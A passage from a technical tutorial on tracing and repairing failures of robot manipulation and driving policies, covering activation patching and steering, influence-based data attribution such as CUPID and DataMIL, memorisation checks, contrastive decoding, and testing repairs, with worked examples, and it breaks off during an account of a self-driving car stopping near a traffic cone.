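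In the last two rows of the Long column, blocking the exchange of information between images and text lowered success to 0%, but adding a second block raised it to 71.5%. So the first block can't have caused failures only by removing necessary information. Text that the network has processed without the images may mislead the action expert, and the second block would then help by hiding that text. *VLA-Trace* therefore treats a knockout as a test of what the policy needs under that intervention, not as a model of how it fails by itself.

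### Information that the policy holds but does not use

When a robot handles the wrong object, its network may lack information about the right one, or it may encode that information without acting on it. *Encoded but Not in Control* tested this by keeping the scene the same, changing the instruction to name another object that was visible and within reach, and recording which object the robot went for.

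| Policy | Setting | New object | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 | Six physical scenes | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | Six physical scenes | 4.2% | 94.2% |

With the ordinary instructions, all four policies succeed more than 98% of the time on these simulated tasks. Robot datasets often pair each scene with a single task, so a policy can learn to recognise the scene and ignore which object the instruction names. The standard success rate can't reveal this, because the instruction always names the task paired with the scene.

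Linear probes accurately recovered the newly named object from the activations, so the instruction does reach the inside of these networks. This is weak evidence by itself, since the name is part of the input. The researchers also applied the final step that turns activations into actions to the intermediate layers, to see what action each would predict. Replacing the original instruction with a random sentence changed these predictions most, naming another visible object changed them less, and naming an absent object changed them least. The words therefore have some influence on the action, but seldom enough to redirect the arm.

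*Not All Features Are Created Equal* places the fault in the path that produces the action, but *Encoded but Not in Control* found that it can occur earlier. Attention from the word for the target could stay on the original object after the instruction named a different one, in which case the network registers the word but fails to link it to the right part of the image. The same paper found that activations grouped by object before fine-tuning and by scene afterwards, so fine-tuning probably strengthened the tendency to stay on the original object.

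*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* looked for the layers of GR00T N1.7 and π0.5 where the instruction's wording matters. The researchers took 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and altered the instruction by using synonyms or more general words, swapping directions, naming objects not in the scene, or removing the text. They then patched activations from the original instruction into the action expert and measured the change in the flow-matching loss. Swapping directions, such as "left" for "right", had the largest effects in the early layers of both models. Naming an absent object had little effect. In GR00T N1.7, the effects were strongest around the early layers that read from the vision-language part, while in π0.5 they were spread over the earliest layers and some later ones.

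These results show that the wording affects the action, but not that the policy understands the wording. The loss always compares the prediction with the original demonstration, so if the instruction changes from the left plate to the right one, a policy that correctly turns right gets a high loss, and so does one that is confused. The researchers never let the policies act on the altered instructions, so they couldn't tell these cases apart.

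A restoration experiment in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* gives the best evidence that a policy can use this information. The experiment replaced the instruction with meaningless function words of the same length, so every other token kept its position. It then added a single direction to the instruction tokens in an early layer of π0.5's vision-language part. This direction was the average difference between the activations for the real instruction and for the filler words.

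| Condition | Completed the chosen task |
|---|---|
| Real instruction | 139 of 150 |
| Filler only | 12 of 150 |
| Filler plus the task's direction | 113 of 150 |
| Filler plus a random direction of equal length | 6 of 150 |
| Filler plus another task's direction | 2 of 150 |

This test avoids the weakness of the injection experiments, because the change comes early and the policy still has to find the object in the current image. The edit worked in layers 2 and 5 but not in layers 9 and 13, so the network processes the instruction in its early layers. Similar edits worked in three of the four other VLAs, though SmolVLA needed a separate vector for each word position, and failed in a variant of OpenVLA. However, the researchers computed each direction from runs in the same scene. The experiment shows that π0.5 acts on its representation of the task when it has no competing instruction, but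 not that the same edit would overcome the habit that a familiar scene triggers.

### Steering

Adding a direction while the policy runs is called steering. In its simplest form,

h′ = h + λ · v

where h is the activation, v is a vector of length 1, and λ sets the strength. To test whether a direction matters, the engineer should add it at several strengths and compare each with random vectors of the same length. A direction taken from a different task is an even better control, because it resembles natural activations more closely than a random one does. Without such controls, an engineer may credit the direction with an effect that any push of that size would have.

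*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* steers with directions that are already in the network's weights. Each transformer layer contains a block that outputs a sum Σ fᵢ(x) · wᵢ. The vectors wᵢ are fixed, and the input x determines how strongly each neuron i contributes. Each wᵢ can be read as a list of favoured words or action tokens, so the researchers could pick out neurons associated with words such as "slow". Setting the strength of a chosen group S to a fixed value α adds this vector to the output:

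Σ over i in S of (α − fᵢ(x)) · wᵢ

In simulation with OpenVLA, steering groups of "fast" neurons moved the hand 27.73% further on average than steering groups of "slow" ones. The effect ranged from slightly negative to large, depending on the number of neurons and the value of α. Steering "up" neurons in only the early layers had almost no effect, while steering them in only the late layers worked nearly as well as steering them in all layers.

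The physical tests used a different policy, π0-FAST, on a UR5 arm. The researchers fine-tuned it on demonstrations that varied in the height or speed of the movement, but the instructions didn't mention these differences. In ten runs per condition, steering the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths, while steering the "high" neurons changed little compared with no steering. Steering random neurons also made little difference, which supports the choice of neurons. The speed test is weaker evidence because the computer calculated the steered actions but the arm executed only the unsteered ones. The "slow" result therefore applies only to the commands and doesn't show that the arm can finish a task at the slower speed.

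Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, calculate how strong the push should be. They train a linear probe that estimates a quantity, such as the height of the hand, from the average activation x of all tokens in a layer: ξ̂ = W · x + b. The user sets an allowed range for ξ̂. If the estimate exceeds the upper limit ξ_max, the method adds the smallest vector that brings it back to the limit:

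u = (ξ_max − ξ̂) · W / ‖W‖²

A matching formula covers the lower limit. If W = (3, 4), the estimate is 7 and the upper limit is 2, then u = −5 · (3, 4) / 25 = (−0.6, −0.8). The estimate changes by W · u = −5, which brings it to 2. The method adds the same u to every token, and Buurmeijer and colleagues prove that this is the smallest total change that shifts the average by that amount. When the estimate is already within the range, the method changes nothing, so it is gentler than a constant push.

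Buurmeijer and colleagues tested probes on four VLAs and found that the probes decoded the robot's state more accurately than its actions. With π0.5, in LIBERO and on a physical arm, their method kept the robot within the chosen limits more often while it continued to do its tasks, and added about 1% to the computing time.

Using this method for diagnosis assumes that the network itself uses the direction W. Training picks W because it predicts the quantity well, but the layers that produce the action may use a different direction. MIND's reversed clamping results on π0.5 show that clamping even a well-labelled feature can have an unexpected effect.

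Researchers have also applied steering to world action models, such as FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict future camera images as well as actions. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) finds that how well steering works on these models depends on their architecture, so an engineer who has found a useful direction in one kind of policy can't assume that the same method will work in another. Most steering methods push one layer without checking the result. The paper instead treats the model's successive computations as a simplified dynamical system and uses feedback to adjust the push.

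### How an intervention can mislead

An intervention can put the network into a state that never occurs naturally. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* measured how far injected activations lie from natural ones, using a distance that accounts for the spread of the natural activations. In layer 16, the average distance was 46.9 for injected activations and 18.0 for natural ones from tasks left out of the reference set. Only 0.4% of the injected activations fell within the range that contains 95% of the natural ones. The random vectors were at least as far out but didn't make the arm follow the other task, so distance alone doesn't explain the redirection. It could still explain many failures, so a drop in success after an intervention is weak evidence about the cause of a failure unless a control of equal size leaves the policy working.

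A component may also contribute to a failure even if changing it has no effect. The same study switched off single sparse autoencoder features and found no change in success for 54% of concept-task combinations in π0.5 and 92% in the OpenVLA variant, probably because many features carry the same information. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* suggests that later layers may partly compensate for a disturbance in earlier ones. If patching one layer changes nothing, the engineer should patch several neighbouring layers together before ruling them out.

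Patching a long stretch of a run is also a problem because the robot soon leaves the path on which the engineer recorded the activations. It is safer to patch one decision, then let the policy continue without patching and see whether the grasp succeeds.

Few of these interventions have been tested on physical robots. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* lists five other studies that changed a VLA's activations on a physical robot, but none that copied activations from one task into another. Its own physical test covers one policy and one pair of tasks. In the patching and knockout experiments described here, the researchers also created the difference themselves, by changing the task, the instruction or the network's connections. It is still unknown whether patching can locate the cause of an unplanned failure.

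### Patching the bowl run

The tape gives the engineer an unusually clean pair of inputs. With the arm parked in its logged pose at action 80, the engineer photographs the scene with and without the tape. The two sets of images then differ only in the reflection. The engineer runs the policy on both with the logged noise and copies activations from the taped version into the untaped one. Suppose the results, which are invented, look like this:

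| Activations copied from the taped version | Gripper closes | Error removed |
|---|---|---|
| Image tokens on the rim, layer 3 | 0.3 cm short | 85% |
| The same number of image tokens on the table, layer 3 | 2 cm short | 0% |
| Image tokens on the rim, layer 15 | 1.8 cm short | 10% |
| All action tokens, last layer | At the rim | 100% |

The largest number is the least useful for finding the cause, because replacing the last layer of the action expert reproduces the taped action whatever caused the error. The first two rows show that the reflection initially affects the policy through the tokens on the rim. By layer 15, copying those tokens hardly helps, because the error has already spread to the other tokens and the action expert.

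The table doesn't show whether the reflection distorted the network's estimate of the distance or only triggered the closing. Suppose a probe for the distance from the hand to the rim gives 2 cm with the tape and 0 cm without it, so the distance estimate may have caused the failure. To test this, the engineer can use the formula from Buurmeijer and colleagues to raise the untaped estimate to 2 cm and recompute the action chunk.

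If the gripper now stays open until it reaches the rim, and random pushes of the same length don't have this effect, the misjudged distance very likely caused the early closing. If the estimate changes but the action doesn't, the policy may not use the distance, or it may read it in an earlier layer or along a different direction.

A push that succeeds on one chunk also needs to be tested on the robot. With the lamp on, the engineer can run 20 attempts with the push and 20 with a random push of equal length, in mixed order. The engineer should also try the push with the lamp off. If it spoils those grasps, it may just delay the gripper at any distance, and the misjudged distance remains unproven.

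## Tracing the failure to training data and repairing the policy

If the push repairs the grasp with the lamp on and does no harm with the lamp off, the network very likely misestimates the distance when the rim reflects the lamp. The policy learned this error from demonstrations, which the engineer can change, so it is worth finding out which ones caused it.

### Influence functions

The direct test is to delete one demonstration, train the policy again and compare. With 200 demonstrations, this takes 200 training runs. An influence function estimates the result without any retraining. Let ℓ(z) be the training loss on an example z, and let f be any number that depends on the trained weights, such as the log-probability of one action. If training gave z slightly more weight, f would change at the rate

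Ψ(z) = −∇fᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

The gradient ∇ℓ(z) points towards weights that fit z worse, so giving z more weight in the loss moves the policy's weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole training loss. Its inverse makes the movement large in directions that barely affect the loss on the other examples, and small in directions that would raise it sharply. ∇f converts the movement of the weights into a change in f. Each of the n training examples has a weight of 1/n in the loss, so removing z changes f by about −Ψ(z)/n.

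Suppose a policy has a single weight, the distance short of the rim at which the gripper closes, and learns it from 50 demonstrations by minimizing squared error. The weight will be the average of the demonstrated distances, say 0.2 cm. In one careless demonstration, the gripper closed 5.2 cm short. The formula predicts that removing this demonstration would lower the weight by (5.2 − 0.2)/50 = 0.1 cm. Retraining without it lowers the weight by 5/49, or 0.102 cm.

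For a network with a billion weights, H would have 10¹⁸ entries, so practical versions compress each gradient into a much shorter vector and approximate H from these vectors. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. For both reasons, the scores are safer for ranking demonstrations than for predicting exact changes.

The choice of f determines what the scores measure. For the bowl, a contrastive choice would be f = log π(A | o) − log π(F | o), where A is the chunk that closed short of the rim and F is the foil that closes at the rim. A positive score would then mark a demonstration that made A more likely relative to F.

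### From single actions to task success

Outside robotics, f is usually the loss on a test example. A robot's own runs don't include the correct actions needed to compute a loss, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that low validation loss does not guarantee success anyway. Even if every demonstration in the data is successful, the policy may learn a habit from them that fails in deployment.

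The engineer therefore needs the influence on the success rate J, which depends on friction, contact and everything else outside the network. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, avoid modelling any of that. The probability of a run is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of the world's responses, and only the first kind depends on the weights. If R is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure, the gradient of the average outcome is

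∇J = average over runs of [ R · Σ ∇log π(a′ | s′) ]

where the sum covers every action a′ that the policy took in a situation s′. CUPID puts this gradient in the place of ∇f and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the trained policy, 25 times on a robot or 100 times in simulation, and record R for each run.
2. For every action in these runs and every step of every demonstration, compute the influence of that step on the log-probability of that action. Diffusion policies require an approximation here.
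3. For each demonstration, add up the influences on a run, multiply by R, divide by the length of the run, and average over the runs.
4. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores, or add the highest-scoring ones from a new batch, and train again.

A demonstration that made the actions of failed runs more likely gets a negative score. One that supported successful runs gets a positive score.

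### What CUPID found in simulation and on a robot arm

The simulated tests used three tasks from RoboMimic, a benchmark whose demonstrations come from operators of varying skill and carry quality labels. A competing method, DemInf, selected the demonstrations with the best labels, yet policies trained on CUPID's selection did as well or better. Smooth, expert-looking demonstrations are therefore not always the most useful. On a two-armed transport task, a policy trained on less than a third of the 300 demonstrations, selected by a version of CUPID that also penalises erratic ones, beat the official diffusion policy. About 15% of the data was enough for the lifting task, but on the Square task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

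Experiments on three Franka arm tasks are closer to diagnosis. In the first, the robot tied a rope around a cleat, and curating the data improved the base policy's success rate by 38%.

In the second, the robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf. In two thirds of the demonstrations, the demonstrator slid the bin, and in the rest they picked it up and repositioned it first. Agia and colleagues then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which the cameras could not show, and sliding stopped working. The base policy always slid the bin and failed every time. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and after retraining on the curated data, the policy succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs. CUPID did this without any successful runs, whereas Demo-SCORE, which learns to tell successful from failed runs, needs at least one.

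The third task shows that CUPID does more than find features that accompany failure. The robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically otherwise. In the training data, horizontal pulls mostly occurred in front of a white background. When tested with a white background, the base policy often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, causing that book to fall, and it succeeded in 44% of runs. Demo-SCORE appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book, which was present when they occurred. CUPID gave low scores to horizontal pulls in front of white, and success rose to 84%. With 25 runs per policy, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.007 for the difference.

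Retraining confirms that the removed group of demonstrations mattered, but not that each one did harm. The ranking ignores how demonstrations interact, and computing it takes about as much computation as training the policy. The ranking stabilized after 25 to 50 runs on the two simpler simulated tasks and after 50 to 100 on the transport task. CUPID also returns a list of demonstrations without identifying what they have in common. In the bookshelf task, the researchers could recognize the background as the common factor because they had built it in, but an engineer has to watch the low-scoring demonstrations and look for the pattern.

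*ATHENA* makes the same kind of estimate practical for VLAs. By compressing gradients layer by layer, it cut the computation for 50 simulated tasks from 8,055 to 26 GPU-hours. On six physical tasks, π0 succeeded in 68% of attempts after training on the two thirds of the data that *ATHENA* kept, 60% after training on all of it, and 50% after training on a random two thirds. With 25 attempts per task, the improvement over training on all the data is 102 successes against 90, which chance could easily produce. The improvement over random removal is much more convincing.

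### DataMIL: scoring data without running the robot

*DataMIL* (Dass, Khaddaj et al., 2025) uses a datamodel, a simple function that predicts how well a policy would perform after training on any given subset of the data. The datamodel gives each example a score, and its prediction is the sum of the scores of the examples in the subset. The most direct way to get the scores is to train many policies on random subsets, measure how well each performs, and fit the scores by linear regression. For large policies, *DataMIL* instead differentiates through the training process.

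To avoid running the robot, they measure performance by the loss on a few held-out demonstrations of the target task. Because the loss can be a poor guide to a finished policy's success, they checked this measure on a simulated task. Policies trained on data chosen by the loss succeeded only slightly less often than those trained on data chosen by actual outcomes, and about seven times as often as those trained on all the data. The loss is apparently still useful for choosing training examples. On 50 simulated tasks, the method beat the best alternative by 10%. It also had the highest success rates on physical robots, including one whose type was absent from the pool of data.

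They found that the most helpful and most harmful examples are usually hard to tell apart by eye and often come from the same robot and dataset, because similar scenes can go with different actions. They also found that scores for single steps are noisy, so it is better to score whole demonstrations or long segments. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) found the same noise and reduced it by scoring each training step by its strongest influence on any one validation step instead of its average influence.

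To diagnose a failure, CUPID starts from the robot's failed runs, while DataMIL starts from examples of the correct behaviour. An engineer with five good demonstrations of grasping the bowl under the lamp could use them as DataMIL's target and see which existing data raises the loss on them. This takes several times as much compute as training on all the data, so it suits recurring failures.

### Policies that replay their demonstrations

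A much cheaper method may be enough when the policy learned from little data. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a diffusion policy to grasp a cup with 30 demonstrations, one for each position on a grid. They then compared its output with the recorded action sequences using the score

S = 1 − d₁ / d₁₂

Here d₁ is the average distance between the policy's sequence and the closest demonstrated one, and d₁₂ is the distance between that demonstration and the second-closest. A perfect copy scores 1, and a sequence halfway between two demonstrations scores 0.5.

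When a cup stood between two training positions, the policy closely reproduced one of the four neighbouring demonstrations. A general rule for reaching should have produced a movement in between. The policy also nearly copied demonstrations when objects were added to the scene, the lighting changed or the cup was outside the trained area. Even when a picture of a cat or dog replaced the main camera's image, the output matched a recorded sequence. With such unfamiliar images, the policy tended to repeat the same one or two demonstrations. This test is less extreme than it sounds, because the policy still received the wrist camera's image.

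He et al. conclude that the diffusion policy works like a lookup table, in that it finds the training image most similar to the current one and outputs the action stored with it. To test this, they built an actual lookup table. A small network turns the camera images into a vector, and the robot executes the action sequence stored with the most similar training vector. Both the lookup table and the diffusion policy succeeded every time at the 30 trained positions, but the lookup table took 0.009 seconds per decision and the diffusion policy took 2.65.

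The table can also flag scenes for which nothing in memory is similar enough, but the results are sensitive to the cut-off. In seven altered scenes, the table recalled the right demonstration five times and flagged the other two scenes with one cut-off, but flagged all seven with a stricter one.

*Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, the version published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, compares three kinds of policy on the same data. The diffusion policy memorised demonstrated actions and coped well with unfamiliar images. ACT interpolated between demonstrated actions but broke down easily. GR00T, a VLA with extensive pretraining, also interpolated but was robust. Memorising is therefore most likely in a diffusion policy trained from scratch on a few dozen demonstrations. All the tests are small, and a diffusion policy with far more data may start to generalise.

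The finding suggests a diagnosis that takes minutes. The engineer compares the failed action chunk with every chunk in the training data and opens the closest match. Suppose the bowl policy is of this kind, and the closest demonstration is 0.3 cm from the failed chunk and 2.4 cm from the runner-up. Then S = 1 − 0.3/2.4, or about 0.88, so the policy nearly copied it. What the engineer sees in that recording separates three cases:

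- The bowl stood two centimetres nearer in the demonstration. The policy recalled a good movement for the wrong scene, perhaps because the two images share a bright rim.
- The bowl stood in the same place, and the operator also closed short before correcting. The demonstration itself is at fault.
- No demonstration comes close, and S is near 0.5 or below. The policy produced something new, and influence scores are the better tool.

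The engineer should do the same for a few successful runs. If S is high there too, it shows only that the policy copies demonstrations, and the engineer should compare which ones it copied in the successful and failed runs. *Training-free Behavior Cloning* (2026) takes this idea further with a policy that builds each action directly from retrieved demonstrations, so the data behind every movement stays visible.

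### Changing the demonstrations

If the policy reproduces a faulty demonstration, the simplest repair is to delete that demonstration. If two strategies compete and one fails in deployment, removing some examples of the failing strategy can shift the policy toward the other, as with the recycling bin. A milder option is to give those examples less weight in the loss.

If the training data contains no bowls under a lamp, deleting data can't help, and the engineer has to record new demonstrations that include them. Retraining on failures found by RoboART and RoboMD shows that a small, well-chosen set can be enough. *DISEIL* (2026) automates the choice of which demonstrations to collect. It finds the first point where a failed run's loss stays above a threshold for several steps, groups the failures by what the scene looked like there, and requests demonstrations for one group at a time.

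Failed runs are already available as extra training data, but *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?* (2026) cautions that mixing them with successful runs without careful selection can destabilise training, because the two follow different action distributions.

### Augmenting the detail that misled the policy

An engineer can record the bowl once and edit the lamp in the recording instead of recording the bowl under 50 lamps. This only works for details that should not affect the task, and the robot's user may know best which those are. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues at MIT built a method on this idea in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (2023). Their example is a robot that fails to fetch a glass mug because it trained on ceramic and metal ones.

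After a failure, the user demonstrates the task once in the same scene. The software then edits the scene, changing colours and shapes or removing objects, and looks for the smallest number of edits after which the policy's actions match the demonstration:

minimise the number of changed concepts, subject to |a_cf(t) − a_h(t)| < ε at every step t

Here a_cf is the policy's action in the edited scene and a_h is the user's. The user watches the failed run next to the counterfactual success and says whether the changed detail should matter. If it shouldn't, the software makes a copy of the user's demonstration for each variant of that detail and fine-tunes the policy on the copies.

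Peng and colleagues tested the comparison with 20 people, who each judged 12 failures in three simulated environments. Participants identified the cause significantly more often after watching the counterfactual (p < 0.001 in each environment). The gain was largest in the environment with the most possible causes, a tabletop with 29 shapes and 81 colours. In a pilot with five people who saw only the failure, nobody did better than chance. When the changed detail did matter to the task, participants said so 79% of the time, so they were not simply agreeing with the software.

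In the procedure described, each participant judged the failure first without the counterfactual and then with it, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the failure a second time. The software also had perfect control over the simulated scenes and could try every edit, neither of which is possible in a real kitchen.

For the bowl, the user would be asked whether a reflection on the rim should change the grasp. It should not, so the engineer can add reflections to the existing demonstrations and keep the recorded actions. The edits should vary the position and strength of the reflection, or the policy may learn to handle only reflections from this lamp.

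### Correcting the policy while it runs

Sometimes nobody can retrain the policy, because the weights belong to another company or the robot has to work tomorrow. Instruction rewriting is one such correction. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, change the choice of action instead. Their method runs the policy twice at each decision, once on the camera image o and once on a copy ô from which software has removed the target object. Whatever the policy would do without the object must come from the background or habit. The method reduces the probability of such actions:

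π*(a | o, ℓ) = (1/C) · π(a | o, ℓ) · [ π(a | o, ℓ) / π(a | ô, ℓ) ]^α

ℓ is the instruction, C makes the probabilities add up to 1, and α sets the strength, with 0 leaving the policy unchanged. Suppose a policy gives "close short" a probability of 0.5, "close at the rim" 0.4 and "wait" 0.1. With the bowl removed, the values are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. At α = 1, the corrected probability of closing at the rim is 80%, and closing short falls to 18%. At α = 0.2, which worked best for π0, the two are at 49% and 43%.

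A person or an object detector marks the target in the first frame, one network tracks it, and another replaces it with plausible background. Because diffusion and flow policies don't output probabilities, Wu and colleagues estimate them by drawing 24 actions and fitting a smooth curve to the samples in each action dimension. This treats the dimensions as independent, so when a policy has several ways of acting, half of a left-hand route combined with half of a right-hand one can look probable even though the policy would never choose it.

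They ran three policies 300 times on each of nine simulated tasks, with an automatic detector marking the object:

| Policy | Success alone | Success with the correction | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 16.8% | 25.3% | 50.6% |
| Octo | 13.8% | 17.9% | 29.7% |
| π0 | 63.9% | 69.6% | 8.9% |

Some tasks got worse despite the average gains, with Octo's success at closing a drawer falling from 31% to 21%. They also compared settings of α on the same nine tasks, so the gains may be slightly overstated. On a physical arm, they fine-tuned π0 on ten demonstrations for each of six tasks and made 20 attempts per task. Success rose by 108% on average, and completing a task took 24% longer. The relative gain is large partly because success rates started low. In cube stacking, success doubled from one attempt in 20 to two.

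The method helps when the misleading detail lies outside the object, such as a lamp on the wall or a coloured tablecloth. It could make the bowl failure worse, because the reflection is on the bowl's rim. Removing the bowl also removes the reflection, so the correction would strengthen the policy's response to both.

*Breaking Lock-In* (2026) offers a related method for policies that ignore their instructions. It computes a flow policy's velocity under both the new instruction and the one it was trained on, then amplifies the difference. This requires no probabilities or image editing, but it won't help if the two velocities are the same.

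### Checking the repair

The engineer first restores the original scene and repeats the runs under the same conditions to check whether the failure still occurs. One success does not show that the repair worked, since the faulty policy succeeded in 6 of 20 runs with the lamp on. Recomputing the logged decision at action 80 is also useful, but a policy that has only memorised the repaired scene would pass that check too.

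Testing on close variants can expose this. If the new training images show a desk lamp to the left of a black bowl, the tests should include a window, a lamp on the right and a steel bowl, none of which appear in the new data.

A repaired policy also needs testing on the tasks it could already do, because fine-tuning can erase those skills. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning raised success on new simulated tasks to 93% but reduced it on earlier tasks from 90.8% to 16.6%, with six of them dropping to zero. *RECALL* (2026) describes how this can happen when a repair targets only the diagnosed failures. Recordings of recoveries from failure concentrate on difficult moments, which makes them informative but means they cover little else. Training on them alone made performance on the older tasks collapse, while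 mixing them with the original data preserved it.

How much a given policy will forget is hard to predict. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) also found severe forgetting when VLAs learned physical tasks one after another. But *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that large pretrained models forget much less than small ones trained from scratch, and that replaying stored data sometimes improved performance on old tasks. These results favour keeping the original demonstrations and including them in every repair.

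Retraining changes a policy even when the data stays the same, so the engineer also needs a control: a policy that trained for equally long on the old data, without the reflections. Suppose 20 runs per cell give these invented results:

| Failures in 20 runs | Old policy | Control | Repaired policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl under the lamp | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| New reflections and a steel bowl | 13 | 11 | 3 |
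| Opening a drawer, an older task | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The repair clearly works on the original failure (p = 0.002 against the control), and it also works on new reflections (p = 0.02). The repaired policy may have gotten worse at the drawer task, but five failures against one give p = 0.18, so the runs neither establish forgetting nor rule it out. If 100 runs of each version gave 25 failures against 5, the engineer would have to retrain with more of the old drawer demonstrations before putting the repaired policy back on the robot.

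## Judging whether the explanations help on real robots and vehicles

A successful repair doesn't prove that the explanation behind it was right. Demonstrations of the bowl under the lamp would probably have helped the bowl robot even if the engineer had wrongly blamed the bowl's colour, because the recordings contain the reflection either way. The following tests of a diagnostic tool come closer and closer to the conditions in which an engineer would use it:

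1. The tool finds a fault that researchers planted, so they know the right answer.
2. It predicts how the robot will behave in a situation that nobody has tried.
3. Acting on its answer raises the success rate.
4. People who use it make better decisions than people who don't.
5. It finds the causes of failures in regular service, where nobody arranged the fault.

Consistent explanations can still be wrong. When Ahmed and colleagues refitted MIND's alarm on resampled data, the highest-ranked concept usually stayed among the top three, but MIND's written diagnoses were right about the type of failure only about a third of the time.

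### An accurate copy can be a poor diagnostician

In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) used planted faults to test whether a diagnostic tool can be judged by how well it imitates the policy. They simulated Go2, a four-legged robot, and corrupted one sensor at a time in 37 ways, for example by adding a constant error, freezing a reading or making it drift. A gyroscope error of 0.3 radians per second prevented normal walking in all 16 runs. The policy, a network that turns sensor readings into targets for the 12 leg joints, kept the same weights throughout, and the diagnostic tool had no access to them.

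The tool uses a surrogate, a simpler model that learns to predict the policy's actions from its inputs. For each joint, the surrogate adds a correction r to a regular stride:

action = stride(φ, v) + r,  r = b(φ, v) + Σᵢ cᵢ

Here φ is the point reached in the stride, v is the commanded speed, b is a baseline, and cᵢ is the contribution of sensor input i. The surrogate limits r to between −0.15 and 0.15. The tool looks for moments when r is more than two standard deviations from r̄, its average at the same point of a healthy stride. It then scores each sensor by adding up, over those moments and over the sensor's inputs,

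(cᵢ − c̄ᵢ) · sign(r − r̄)

where c̄ᵢ is the input's usual contribution. Suppose a correction rises from 0.01 to 0.11, the contribution of a leg's angle sensor rises from 0.01 to 0.08, and that of the gyroscope rises from 0.02 to 0.05. The angle sensor scores 0.07 and the gyroscope 0.03, so the tool blames the angle sensor. This is a contrastive explanation whose foil is a healthy stride at the same point.

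Ziegler and colleagues compared this surrogate with one made of boosted decision trees, a standard, very flexible kind of model, trained on the same data. On fault-free runs, the two copied the policy almost equally well, with R² values of 0.9766 and 0.9764, where 1 is a perfect copy. They then used each tool's diagnosis to replace or correct the suspected sensor's reading, and ran the robot again. A run counted as walking if the robot stayed up for 20 seconds and kept close to the commanded velocity.

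| Source of the diagnosis | Faults identified, of 37 | Walking runs, of 640 |
|---|---|---|
| No diagnosis or repair | – | 259 |
| Surrogate with separate stride and corrections | 27 | 429 |
| Boosted-tree surrogate | 5 | 277 |
| Most unusual sensor readings | 8 | 248 |
| Gradients of the policy itself | 33 | 408 |
| The true faulty sensor | 37 | 451 |

The boosted trees copied the policy's actions almost perfectly but were almost useless for diagnosis. Ziegler and colleagues don't establish why, but this can happen when two sensors always rise and fall together in healthy walking. Two models that each use a different one of these sensors then predict the same actions. Their predictions differ when one sensor breaks, which never happens in fault-free runs. Looking for unusual readings didn't work either, probably because a bad sensor makes the robot move oddly, so the healthy sensors give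 unusual readings too.

The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. During development, the researchers picked ten of the faults because the method did well on them. Across the nine of these in the repair test, the share of runs in which the robot walked rose from 32% to 76%, compared with 47% to 60% across the other eleven faults. The surrogate also helped on two other simulated four-legged robots, but gradients worked better, and a different boosted-tree model also improved walking. The study covers one walking policy in simulation, so it doesn't show which surrogate would suit a VLA, but it does show that an engineer can't tell how well a surrogate diagnoses faults from how accurately it imitates the policy. The same caution applies to VisionMask's main score, which also measured agreement with the agent's own actions.

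### Named concepts inside a driving planner

The most detailed attempt to explain a full-sized vehicle's behavior while it drives is CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), which researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional published in *Nature* in September 2026. CW-Net is a layer of named concepts inside a driving planner, the software that chooses the car's path. It is relevant here because the researchers tested its explanations on a physical car and with people, although it is not a contrastive method and was not built to explain a generative robot policy.

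According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the planner first turns camera and lidar data into an internal summary of the surroundings, which can be written as h. CW-Net adds a classifier g that turns h into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner then rates each possible trajectory τ using those scores:

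c = g(h),  rating(τ) = f(c, τ)

In CW-Net, the trajectory depends on h only through the concept scores c. A linear probe reads activations, but the policy doesn't use its output, so the probe can correctly report a cyclist that the policy ignores.

The researchers trained the classifier on 130 million examples of driving scenes with labelled concepts, and trained CW-Net to reproduce the original planner's decisions. Tomov (2026), who works at Motional and helped lead the research, reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that CW-Net's driving performance was within 1% of leading planners'.

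This design guarantees that the concept scores influence the trajectory, but not that they are correct. The published validation results include classification errors, according to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*. The guarantee also covers only the planner that contains the concept layer. An engineer who used CW-Net to explain the original planner would be using it as a surrogate. As with the boosted trees, similar driving performance would be weak evidence that the explanations apply to the original planner.

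### The cone, the parked cars and the cyclist

The researchers put CW-Net in a Motional car with a safety driver and an experimental planner that had known gaps. On a private track, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The display showed a high score for "approaching stopped vehicle", although no such vehicle was there.

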